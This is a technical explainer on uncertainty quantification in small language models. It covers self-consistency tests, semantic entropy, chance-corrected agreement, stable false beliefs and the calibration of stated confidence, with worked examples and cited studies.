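The original version weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it, while a simpler version only counts answers. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that the two give nearly identical distributions on average. Counting is therefore usually good enough, and it also works when a model's probabilities are unavailable.

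Both versions underestimate the true spread, because a small sample misses rare answers. Suppose the second commonest answer is half as likely as the first, the third is a third as likely, and so on. If there are five possible answers, the fifth should appear less than once in ten samples. McCabe and colleagues correct for this with the method that Kalai and colleagues used to estimate how many birthdays never appear in the training text. If *f* with the subscript 1 is the number of answers that occurred exactly once, the estimated coverage of the sample is

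$$C = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Only Mandalay occurred once, so *C* is 0.9. An older formula from ecology, known as Chao–Shen, multiplies each share by *C* and divides each entropy term by the chance that ten samples would include that answer at all:

$$H_{\text{corrected}} = -\sum_i \frac{C p_i \ln (C p_i)}{1-(1-C p_i)^n}$$

This raises the Myanmar result from 0.90 to 1.06 nats. McCabe and colleagues combine the coverage estimate with a second estimate of how many different answers the model can give. They tested their version on five instruction-tuned models of 3.8 to 12 billion parameters, using the entropy of 100 samples as the reference. The mean squared error of a ten-sample estimate fell from 1.82 to 0.83 for the smallest model, Phi-3.5, on biomedical questions.

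### How much agreement guessing produces

A model that guesses can agree with itself often. If it draws each answer at random from a set of possibilities with probabilities *q*, two draws match with probability

$$G = \sum_i q_i^2$$

With four equally likely options, *G* is 0.25. If a model guesses nationality from first names, its answers might have probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives a *G* of 0.66. For a birth year drawn evenly from 50 possibilities, *G* is 0.02.

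An agreement of 0.40 therefore means different things for different questions. Statisticians who study agreement between human raters often subtract the agreement expected by chance:

$$\text{corrected agreement} = \frac{A-G}{1-G}$$

*A* is the observed agreement. A corrected score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than guessing would produce, and a negative score means less than guessing would produce. When *A* is 0.40, the corrected score is 0.39 for the birth year, 0.20 for the four equal options and −0.76 for the skewed pattern.

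The nine-of-ten rule catches a model that guesses evenly among the options, but not one that guesses with a strong preference for one option. With four options, a model that guesses evenly has about a 1 in 8,500 chance of giving nine or more matching answers. A model that guesses the same option 95% of the time passes on 91% of questions.

With greedy decoding, a model gives almost the same answer every time to an identical prompt, whether that answer reflects knowledge or a guess, so resampling at a temperature near zero reveals almost nothing about which it is. Rewording the question is a better test, but a model guessing from a name can still give the same answer to each version. As an extreme case, Elazar and colleagues included in ParaRel a rule that always gives the most common answer for the relation. The rule was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate.

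A real model can also be more consistent than another despite having less knowledge. Elazar and colleagues compared versions of RoBERTa trained on different amounts of text. The version trained on 1 million tokens was 37.1% consistent and 11.2% accurate, while the version trained on 100 million tokens was 31.5% consistent and 22.1% accurate. The first version also had far fewer parameters, so the amount of text may not be the only reason for the difference.

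A high score therefore has to be compared with a baseline, the model's score on similar questions where it can only guess. These questions can leave out the name, as in the earlier test that asked for a nationality without the surname, or ask about invented people. If a model's answers agree 60% of the time on the birthplaces of invented people, 65% agreement on real people is weak evidence that it knows their birthplaces. The baseline has to use the same wordings, decoding rule and temperature. It works best with base models, because an instruction-tuned model may decline to answer about unfamiliar names. Ten replies of "I don't know" match perfectly, so abstentions need to be counted separately.

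### Common faults in the measurements

A paraphrase test is only fair if the rewordings keep the meaning. Elazar and colleagues had graduate students in language processing check 156 pairs of patterns, and the students accepted 95.5% as paraphrases. But in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) found awkward sentences in ParaRel, such as one in which the painter Anne Redpath "died at Edinburgh". They also found questions with two listed answers. For example, the data listed both Sony and Nintendo as the maker of the SNES-CD games console. Removing duplicates reduced the set from 23,097 facts to 21,830. On the corrected version, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA had an agreement of 0.67.

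Awkward wording affected the consistency of every model that Hagström and colleagues tested. They argue that a reliable model should handle mildly awkward wording, since people understand it easily. That is reasonable, but a low score may then reflect difficulty with odd English more than a gap in knowledge. Other questions are too easy because they contain the answer. A model can name Nokia as the maker of the Nokia N9 by copying a word from the question, but models don't always do this. BERT-large named Microsoft, not Yahoo, as the developer of Yahoo! Messenger under three different patterns.

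Automatic rewording takes less work but is more likely to change the meaning. Ganesh and colleagues used it on one of their main benchmarks, Wiki-FACTOR, and did not check that the meaning stayed the same. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, had the model under test, GPT-3.5, write its own rewordings and translations. If a model answers two versions of a question differently after treating them as equivalent, it is inconsistent by its own judgment of what they mean. This argument is weaker for a small model, which may be bad at paraphrasing. Ohmer and colleagues checked the quality of the rewordings separately, and such checks would be even more important with a small model.

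Different forms of the same answer also cause errors. Ohmer and colleagues give the example of a model that names Morocco's capital as "Marrakesh" in English and "Marrakesch" in German. Both answers are wrong, because the capital is Rabat, but they are consistent. A program that compares spelling would count them as different. Yangon also has an older English name, Rangoon. If three of the six Yangon answers had been "Rangoon", exact matching would split the ten answers into groups of 3, 3, 3 and 1. The share of the most common answer would fall from 0.60 to 0.30, agreement would fall from 0.40 to 0.20, and entropy would rise from 0.90 to 1.31 nats, even though the meaning of the answers would be unchanged.

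Answers that partly overlap are harder to score. Elazar and colleagues do not regard a city and its country as contradictory birthplaces, but ParaRel compares exact strings, and Hagström and colleagues found both Glasgow and Scotland among the permitted birthplaces. If a model gives one and then the other, the two answers don't count as a match, even though they don't contradict each other.

A judging model can recognise the same answer in different forms, but it makes mistakes. McCabe and colleagues compared judges with one human annotator on answers from GPT-4o-mini. Judges that checked whether each answer followed from the other agreed with the annotator on 80–89% of pairs. At that rate, a judge would misclassify 5 to 9 of the 45 pairs in a set of ten answers. These errors can make a model look less consistent, if the judge separates answers that mean the same, or more consistent, if it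 groups answers that differ.

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) replaces the judge with distances between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each answer's meaning. In McCabe and colleagues' comparison, simpler methods of this kind agreed with the annotator on 60–82% of pairs. Two different answers, such as dates a year apart, may have very similar embeddings. Ganesh and colleagues avoid judges by using only multiple-choice questions, though they acknowledge that people usually ask questions without options.

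Multiple-choice questions introduce position bias, a preference for an option because of its place in the list. A model that always chooses option A passes the nine-of-ten rule on every question if the order of the options stays the same, as it does in Pinhanez and colleagues' repetitions. Shuffling the options helps only if the researcher compares the content of the chosen options rather than their letters. If a model always picks the first of four shuffled options, its letters match every time, but the contents match only about 25% of the time, the same rate as uniform random guessing.

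Finally, a handful of answers gives only a very rough estimate for any one question. Some ParaRel relations have only two patterns, so each fact scores as either perfectly consistent or perfectly inconsistent. If a model gave three different answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, two independent answers would match 46% of the time, so almost half of such questions would look perfectly consistent. Ten answers give a better but still imprecise estimate. If six of ten independent answers are Yangon, the 95% confidence interval for the model's true rate of giving that answer runs from about 0.26 to 0.88. Averaging over many questions reduces this random error but does not remove the upward bias in the share of the most common answer.

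Adding more rewordings of a question improves a consistency test less if they are all alike. BERT-large had 78.7% agreement between patterns that shared vocabulary and grammatical structure and differed only in details such as tense or word order, compared with 61.1% across all patterns. The two figures cover different sets of patterns, so the gap is only a rough guide to the effect of similar wording, but testing with ten near-copies of a question could easily make a model look more consistent than it would be with ten different users.

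## Whether consistency separates knowledge from guessing

Many methods for detecting false answers rely on consistency. They treat an answer as more likely to be right if the model gives it again when someone rewords or repeats the question. The argument for this has two premises and a conclusion:

- If a model knows a fact, its answers stay the same.
- If a model is guessing, its answers vary.
- So if its answers stay the same, the model probably knows the fact.

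The conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises leave out stable false beliefs, such as Model B's "Yangon". The argument works only if few of the questions people ask involve such beliefs. Both premises also have exceptions, so a consistent answer can make it more likely, but not certain, that the model knows the fact. How much more likely depends on the mix of questions.

### A formula for three groups of questions

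Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions, guesses on a share *g* and has a false belief about a share *f*, and the three shares add up to 1. Each group has its own chance of passing a consistency test, such as the nine-of-ten rule. Call these chances *c* with the subscripts *k*, *g* and *f*. Assume that the model is always right when it knows the answer and always wrong when it has a false belief, and that its guesses are right with probability *r*, whether or not they are consistent. The probability that a consistent answer is right is then

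$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{consistent}) = \frac{k\,c_k + g\,c_g\,r}{k\,c_k + g\,c_g + f\,c_f}$$

The denominator is the share of all questions that pass the test, and the numerator is the share that pass with a right answer.

A hypothetical small model knows 30% of the answers, guesses on 60% of the questions and has false beliefs about the other 10%. Its answers are consistent 90% of the time when it knows the fact or has a false belief, and 10% when it guesses. One guess in five is right. The table shows the results for 1,000 questions.

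| Group | Questions | Right | Consistent | Consistent and right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 300 | 300 | 270 | 270 |
| Guessed | 600 | 120 | 60 | 12 |
| Falsely believed | 100 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 420 | 420 | 282 |

The model answers 42% of all questions correctly. It is right on 67% of the questions it answers consistently (282 of 420) and on 24% of the rest (138 of 580). Consistent answers are therefore more likely to be right, but a third of them are still wrong. Of the 138 consistent wrong answers, 90 come from false beliefs and 48 from guesses that happened to repeat.

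A stricter test could remove the repeated guesses, but not the false beliefs. Even if no guesses passed, only 270 of the remaining 360 consistent answers (75%) would be right. Asking the same model more times can't raise this limit if its false beliefs are as stable as its knowledge.

Small changes to the example have large effects:

| Change to the example | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy on consistent answers |
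|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 67% |
| No false beliefs, 70% guesses | 44% | 84% |
| 20% false beliefs, 50% guesses | 40% | 56% |
| Guesses are consistent half the time | 42% | 50% |

A model can also give a consistent, correct answer without knowing the fact, for example by guessing that anyone named Giuseppe is Italian. If 80% of the consistent guesses in the original example were right instead of 20%, accuracy on consistent answers would rise from 67% to 76%. But the share of consistent answers that came from knowledge would still be 270 of 420, or 64%.

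### How often wrong answers repeat

On trivia questions, wrong answers usually vary from one sample to the next. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sampled 16 answers from Qwen2.5-7B to each of 5,000 TriviaQA questions and kept the 1,149 questions on which all 16 were wrong. For each of these questions, it measured the share of the 16 answers that matched the most common one.

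| Share of the most common wrong answer | Questions | Percentage | Model's average judgement that it could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 840 | 73% | 0.41 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 178 | 15% | 0.49 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 71 | 6% | 0.57 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 29 | 3% | 0.59 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 31 | 3% | 0.81 |

For almost three-quarters of these questions, no wrong answer appeared more than three times in 16 answers. Only 31 questions had a consistency above 0.8, meaning at least 13 of the answers matched. This undercounts stable errors, because the table excludes a question with 15 identical wrong answers and one right one.

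The table doesn't show how often consistent answers are right, since that also depends on the other 3,851 questions. For trivia, though, they are probably right a high proportion of the time. The original model answered about two-thirds of a separate set of 1,000 TriviaQA questions correctly. If 2,000 of the 5,000 questions had stable right answers and the true number of stable errors was 310, ten times the number found, consistent answers would still be right 87% of the time.

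The last column of the table comes from asking the model whether it can answer the question correctly. The score is the probability of "Yes" as a share of the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The model never answered any of these questions correctly, and Fu and colleagues had trained it to make this judgement, yet its average score doubled from the least to the most consistent group. For individual questions, the score is only weakly linked to consistency, with a rank correlation of 0.24, and there was no comparison with a model without this training. Still, the result suggests that asking a model whether it knows the answer is a poor way to check its consistent answers, because consistency and the model's own judgement can both be misleading on the same questions.

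Guesses can also be very stable, especially when there are few possible answers. Ganesh and colleagues tested models on two benchmarks of true-or-false claims, FEVER and TrueFalse, using 50 prompts, each with a different random set of solved examples. The table shows how often the models were right and how many claims they judged differently under different prompts.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Claims with a changed verdict |
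|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom-7.1B | FEVER | 50.0% | 0.6% |
| Bloom-7.1B | TrueFalse | 50.2% | 100% |
| OPT-6.7B | FEVER | 55.5% | 99.0% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | TrueFalse | 92.8% | 12.8% |

On both benchmarks, Bloom-7.1B did no better than chance. Its verdict changed on every TrueFalse claim but on almost no FEVER claims, probably because it gave nearly every FEVER claim the same verdict. A consistency test would accept almost all of its FEVER answers. The 99% and 100% figures exaggerate how much the answers vary, because a claim counts as changed if even one verdict in 50 differs. The 0.6% figure doesn't have this problem, and it shows that a model can be almost perfectly consistent without any sign of knowledge.

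### Whether detection scores respond to correctness

If consistency and correctness can separate this easily, methods that detect uncertainty may pick up only consistency. Ganesh and colleagues tested this with four scores, each calculated from a single standard prompt:

- *Perplexity* measures how improbable the chosen answer is, adjusted for its length.
- *Entropy* measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options.
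- *Surprisal* compares the model's internal representation of the question with its representation of the question and answer together.
- *SelfCheck* is the probability of "Yes" when the prompt asks whether the chosen answer is correct.

They averaged each score separately over right and wrong answers for each of 16 models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. They then tested whether the difference between the two averages tended to have the same sign across the models. They repeated the test comparing consistent with inconsistent answers, using a self-consistency of 0.8 as the cutoff. The table counts the differences that were statistically significant at the 5% level.

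| Benchmark | Right and wrong answers differ | Consistent and inconsistent answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0 of 4 scores | 4 of 4 |
| Wiki-FACTOR | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Med-HALT | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Ganesh and colleagues conclude that detection methods detect consistency and not correctness. This conclusion fits TruthfulQA but is too strong for the other two benchmarks, where most of the scores also differed between right and wrong answers. The three-group formula predicts this pattern. A score that tracks consistency will also track correctness when guesses cause most errors, but not when false beliefs do.

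The tests also don't measure how large the differences are. A tiny difference can be significant if it goes the same way in nearly all the models, and a significant difference may even mean that wrong answers look more certain than right ones. Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may hide some of the scores' predictive power.

One of their extra results is puzzling. When the line dividing consistent from inconsistent answers was set at 0.7, all 12 consistency tests were significant, but the number of significant correctness tests fell from six to four. Moving that line should not affect a comparison of right and wrong answers. The overall pattern is therefore more reliable than any individual test.

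These were also multiple-choice tests, which leave no room for the wide scatter of wrong answers that Fu and colleagues found.

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested detection on free-text answers as well, using four instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each model answered 50 questions from each of three datasets, TruthfulQA, Natural Questions and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions), for a total of 600 answers. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a detection method gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

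Agreement among five samples at temperature 0.7 separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.638. Asking the model to rate its own answer did slightly better, at 0.688. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.473, so right answers tended to have slightly higher entropy than wrong ones. Cherif reversed the score, which raised the AUROC to only 0.527, and someone without an answer key would not know to reverse it.

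Cherif suggests that small models converge on common misconceptions when they are wrong but phrase right answers in many ways. The results by question set don't support this well. On TruthfulQA, whose questions are largely about misconceptions, the original score worked slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.55. The AUROC on ARC-Challenge was 0.30, but the four models gave only five wrong answers out of 200, so a few unusual answers could account for most of the reversal. Grouping errors are another possible cause, because right answers phrased in different ways should not raise semantic entropy if the grouping by meaning works.

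The study's best results also rest on little data. Agreement among samples had an AUROC of 0.93 on ARC-Challenge, again based on only five wrong answers. On TruthfulQA it reached 0.915 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but all four models together gave only 14 right answers there. Across all four models, the AUROC was 0.68 on TruthfulQA and 0.64 on Natural Questions. These figures are probably closer to what a user could expect.

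Cherif also sorted all 600 answers by agreement and divided them into eight equal groups. In the most consistent group, 64% of the answers were right, compared with 27% in the least consistent group and about 43% overall. These figures happen to be close to those for the imaginary model (67%, 24% and 42%). Some of the difference may come from the question sets, because the models were right on 97.5% of the ARC-Challenge questions and 7% of the TruthfulQA questions. A group with more ARC-Challenge answers would be more accurate even if agreement were unrelated to accuracy within each set.

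After fine-tuning, these methods can be barely better than chance at separating correct answers from wrong ones. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for five passes on the answers to 5,000 TriviaQA questions. Its accuracy rose from 68% to 87% on those questions but fell from 67% to 55% on 1,000 others. On those 1,000, the AUROC was 0.531 for agreement in the wording of sampled answers, 0.567 for agreement in meaning and 0.526 for semantic entropy. Fu and colleagues did not report these three scores for the original model, so the size of the drop is unknown, but the AUROC of a score based on token probability fell from 0.730 to 0.541.

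Fu and colleagues think the training changed the probabilities and sampling behaviour that such methods depend on. Training a model to produce thousands of answers may also make its guesses more consistent, which would raise *c<sub>g</sub>* in the formula and make consistent answers less reliable. The experiment did not measure this directly.

### Errors about facts the model knows

Known facts also do not always produce stable answers, as with the "Arctic fox" answer from Llama-3.1-8B. Simhi and colleagues looked for such errors in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They generated six answers to each question, one with greedy decoding and five sampled at temperature 0.5. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if all six were wrong. Fewer than 6% of questions had a mix of right and wrong answers.

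They then asked the known questions again with four kinds of prompt: instructions to be truthful, messages from a hesitant and nervous user, prompts resembling ordinary requests, and a misspelled story about a weak student who only needed to pass a test. Depending on the model and prompt, the models incorrectly answered 3.7–6.4% of the known TriviaQA questions and 7.1–13.9% of the known Natural Questions. With the ordinary requests, the error rates were still 3.7–5.2% on TriviaQA and 7.1–10.6% on Natural Questions.

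To check that the models had these facts, Simhi and colleagues used steering, which changes a model's internal state while it answers. They calculated the average difference between the internal states for right and wrong answers and added it to the state for a new question. This corrected 13–21% of the errors on known questions and 5–7% of those on unknown ones. The higher correction rate on known questions supports the classification, although most errors in both groups remained.

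The next step was to find out how many of the errors on known questions were confident. Simhi and colleagues used three measures of certainty: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers:

$$T^* = \arg\min_t \left(\text{wrong answers with certainty above } t + \text{right answers with certainty below } t\right)$$

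Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions were above the certainty threshold, depending partly on the measure. For the base version of Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, 40% of the errors counted as certain by token probability but only 20% by semantic entropy, the only one of the three measures that compares several answers.

Almost any confidence threshold would class some errors as confident, so finding some is not surprising. Simhi and colleagues therefore checked whether the same questions produced confident errors under different styles of ordinary request. For Llama on Natural Questions, the overlap between two styles averaged 26% when token probability measured confidence and 16% when semantic entropy did. Randomly chosen sets of errors, matched in size, overlapped by about 5%. Confident errors therefore recur across styles more often than chance would predict, but most appeared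 under only one of the two styles, so rewording the prompt should expose many of them.

Methods that rely on certainty did much worse on these confident errors than on errors in general, partly because the researchers selected these errors for their high certainty. A classifier trained on the model's internal states did better on them, which suggests that those states contain information about errors that is missing from the certainty scores.

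Confident errors about known facts probably reduce the value of consistency less than false beliefs do. On Natural Questions, Mistral-7B answered about 9% of known questions incorrectly under ordinary requests, and 20–40% of those errors were confident, so it made confident errors on roughly 2–4% of known questions. If 3% of the imaginary model's consistent answers to known questions were wrong, accuracy on its consistent answers would fall only from 67% to 65%.

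However, the study defines knowledge partly by consistency, which excludes facts that a model retrieves only some of the time. The answer to the Nobel Peace Prize question in Ricco and colleagues' geometric study of small models may be one such fact, and a consistency test would reject the right answer along with the wrong ones. The hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out* is a more extreme case. If such facts count as knowledge, known facts produce stable answers less often.

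### When the model can look up the answer

If a model can search for documents, its answers may vary because the search results vary. Ganesh and colleagues added Wikipedia passages, found by a word-matching search, to the questions in Wiki-FACTOR and FEVER. More questions then had consistently right answers, but many consistently wrong answers began to change with the wording.

One question was about the year a bar owner named Tarracino retired, which was 1989. Without search, Llama3-8B-Instruct usually chose 1992. With search, some rewordings of the question retrieved a passage with the right year and the model chose 1989, while others didn't and it kept its old answer. Its self-consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.45 even though its answers had improved. On another question, about a boxing coach, the model was usually right without search, but irrelevant passages led it to choose wrong answers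 under some wordings, and its self-consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.49.

On Wiki-FACTOR, rewording changed the retrieved document for 73% of the questions that Llama3-8B-Instruct answered inconsistently, compared with 45% of those it answered consistently wrong and 27% of those it answered consistently right. On FEVER the three figures were 93%, 90% and 88%, so changes in the documents explain much less of the inconsistency there. When a system uses search, an inconsistent answer may therefore reflect the search more than the facts stored in the model.

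### Misconceptions and obscure details

How consistently a model answers closed-book questions depends on the subject. Ganesh and colleagues found that most errors on TruthfulQA were stable. Across the 16 models they tested, changing the prompt changed the answers to 14–23% of TruthfulQA questions, compared with 31–70% of Med-HALT questions. Llama2-7B-Chat had similar accuracy on both (31% and 34%), but its answers changed on 19% of TruthfulQA questions and 70% of Med-HALT questions.

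The comparison isn't entirely fair because the researchers reordered six solved examples for TruthfulQA but reordered the answer options for Med-HALT. Reordering the options can also expose a preference for a position in the list. But the number of prompts does not explain the gap, since they used 50 for TruthfulQA and only 20 for Med-HALT.

The wrong answers suggest that the difference is at least partly real. Llama3-8B-Instruct consistently chose Rosa Parks when asked who was the first person to refuse to give up her seat on a bus to a white passenger during the US civil rights movement. Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier, but her story is far less well known. When the model's answers varied on Med-HALT, they were often numbers. For example, it said the minimum number of lobes needed to form a permanent tooth was 1, 2, 3 or 4, depending on the order of the options.

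The three-group formula shows how this affects a consistency test. The shares below are invented, and the other values come from the first example.

| Type of question | Known | Guessed | Falsely believed | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy on consistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular misconceptions | 20% | 10% | 70% | 22% | 22% |
| Obscure technical details | 15% | 75% | 10% | 30% | 50% |

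For the misconceptions, consistency doesn't indicate whether an answer is right, because most answers pass the test and false ones are as likely to pass as true ones. The model's knowledge is stable and its guesses vary, but the argument still fails here because false beliefs are common. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy has the same limit.

Consistency is more useful for obscure technical details because most guesses about them vary, though some do not. When asked about the role of magnesium in the oral polio vaccine, Llama3-8B-Instruct consistently chose "antiinfective", although magnesium acts as a stabiliser. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that the model may have linked magnesium with protection against infection, since people often associate magnesium supplements with the immune system. If so, the model guessed from a strong association rather than recalling a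 false statement it had learned about the vaccine. Repeating the question cannot distinguish that kind of guess from a false belief or from knowledge.

Guesses are therefore least likely to vary when a question has only a few possible answers or contains a strong clue, such as a first name that suggests a nationality. They are most likely to vary when a question has many plausible answers and no obvious favourite, as many of the trivia questions that Fu and colleagues used do. A consistent answer to such a question is good evidence of knowledge, unless a popular myth leads the model to the same wrong answer every time.

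## Whether small models' confidence matches their accuracy

A consistent answer is often more likely to be right than an inconsistent one, but users can't judge from consistency alone how likely it is to be right. They need confidence scores that match accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are correct. Small models' scores can match accuracy closely or be far off, depending on where the scores come from and how developers trained the model.

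### Three sources of confidence

Token probability is the probability a model assigns to the tokens of its answer. A program can read it from a single run. Answer frequency is the share of sampled answers that match the most common one. Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model writes when asked how sure it is. It is the easiest of the three to get from a chatbot because it takes only one text reply.

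These scores can differ for the same answer. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.25 to the reply "Yangon", 0.15 to "It's Yangon" and 0.10 to "The capital is Yangon", and the rest to replies that name other cities. None of the three replies has a probability above 0.25, but the model names Yangon in half of all samples at temperature 1.

How often a model gives an answer also depends on the temperature. In the earlier example with one token per city, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raised Yangon's share from 50% to about 66%. Yangon was the most common answer at both temperatures, so its higher share does not make it more likely to be right.

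When a model states its confidence as a number, it generates that number as text, like the rest of its answer. The number depends on which numbers tend to follow such answers in the training text and on which replies later training rewarded. Nothing in this process ties "90%" to answers with a probability of 0.9.

One of the scores used in *Inside-Out*, the probability of "True", comes from Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who called it P(True). It is the probability a model assigns to the token "True" when evaluating an answer, not the probability of the answer itself.

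A model's confidence in an answer depends partly on who seems to have given it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six instruction-tuned models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU. They put the same answer in either the model's earlier reply or the user's message. When it was in the model's reply, P(True), the probability the model assigns to the answer being true, was 16 percentage points higher on average, and the confidence the model stated as a percentage was 18 points higher. For Gemma 3 4B, the gap in P(True) was 31 points. Because the answer was the same in both places, the two scores cannot both equal its chance of being right.

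### Two measures of calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, then compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Here *n_b* is the number of answers in bin *b*, and *N* is the total number of answers. If a model always gives 90% confidence and is right 40% of the time, all its answers fall into one bin and its calibration error is 0.50. If a second model also always gives 90% but is right 75% of the time, its error is 0.15. The second model is better calibrated even though it expresses the same confidence as the first.

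The choice of bins affects the measured calibration error. Suppose a model is right on 40% of questions and gives 95% confidence to its right answers and 91% to its wrong ones. The error is 0.53 with bins ten points wide, which group all the answers together, and 0.57 with bins five points wide, which separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence *c* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

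$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. The model that always gives 90% and is right 40% of the time scores 0.4 × 0.1² + 0.6 × 0.9², or 0.49. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

$$(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The expected score is lowest when *c* equals *p*, so overstating or understating confidence makes it worse. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. The second term depends only on *p*, so the Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy. A model that guesses among four options and always gives 25% scores 0.1875, the same as a model that is right 75% of the time and always gives 75%.

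### Calibration and discrimination

AUROC again measures discrimination, a model's ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Ties between a right and a wrong answer count as half, so a model that always gives the same confidence scores 0.5, no better than chance. The table compares four imaginary models that each answer 40% of questions correctly.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
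|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Always 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 95% when right, 91% when wrong | 0.53 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 70% on half the questions and 10% on the rest, with matching accuracy | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

The model that always gives 40% is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't tell from its scores which answers to check. The model that gives 95% to its right answers and 91% to its wrong ones is badly overconfident, but a user could remove exactly the wrong answers by rejecting everything below 95%.

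A developer can improve calibration without improving discrimination. Usually, the developer tests the model on questions with known answers and uses the results to convert its confidence scores, for instance by replacing 90% with 40%. If the conversion keeps the scores in the same order, the AUROC doesn't change. One such method, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve to the test results. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, applied it to the stated confidence of Qwen2.5-0.5B on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. The ECE fell from 0.497 to 0.022, but the AUROC stayed at 0.522. The converted scores are therefore not much more useful than giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's overall accuracy of about one third.

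A simpler method, temperature scaling, cannot calibrate some small models at all. It divides the log-odds of each score by a constant *T*, which is separate from the sampling temperature:

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{c}{1-c}\right)$$

With *T* = 2, a score of 90% becomes 75%, and with *T* = 100 it becomes 50.5%, but no value of *T* brings it below 50%. If every score starts above 50% and the model is right 40% of the time, the ECE stays above 0.10. Shen tested eleven models on two benchmarks, and this limit kept the error from falling further in eight of the 22 combinations.

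### Stated confidence hardly changes with size

The eleven instruction-tuned models, which had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA at temperature 0. For each question, they gave a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. Every model's median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% on both benchmarks. The table gives Shen's ARC-Challenge results for nine of the models, before any conversion of the scores.

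| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.4% | 0.546 | 0.531 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.5% | 0.240 | 0.533 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% | 0.164 | 0.538 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.516 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.6% | 0.224 | 0.544 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.509 |

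Larger models were better calibrated because even the smallest models were highly confident, and accuracy rose towards that confidence with size. Between Gemma 3 1B and 4B, accuracy rose by 47 percentage points and the ECE fell by 0.46. On TruthfulQA, which is harder, the ECE was higher but fell about as much with size. It was 0.631 for Qwen2.5 0.5B and 0.129 for the 14B version, which was right 78.5% of the time.

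The models' high confidence does not seem to come from the wording of one prompt. When Shen reworded the prompt for three of the models, median confidence on TruthfulQA was still 90–95%, while accuracy ranged from 27% to 78%. Both benchmarks are multiple choice, though, so they don't show how confident the models would be in answers they wrote themselves.

Most of the AUROC values are close to 0.5, so the stated numbers are also a poor guide to which answers are wrong. Shen looked for a threshold above which, with 95% statistical confidence, no more than 20% of answers would be wrong. Only three of the 22 combinations had one: Qwen2.5 7B and 14B on ARC-Challenge, and 14B on TruthfulQA. Both models were right about 90% of the time on ARC-Challenge, so their error rate there was under 20% even without a threshold. Each threshold was based on only 200 test questions, and more models might have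 passed with a larger set.

Some much larger models vary their stated confidence. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 leading commercial models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some were impossible to answer without inside knowledge, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 used the full range of confidence and had a Brier score of 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the same score and answered 82.7% correctly. Always stating 83% confidence would have scored 0.143, so its confidence must have helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. But five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst, at 0.367.

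### When a model judges its own answers

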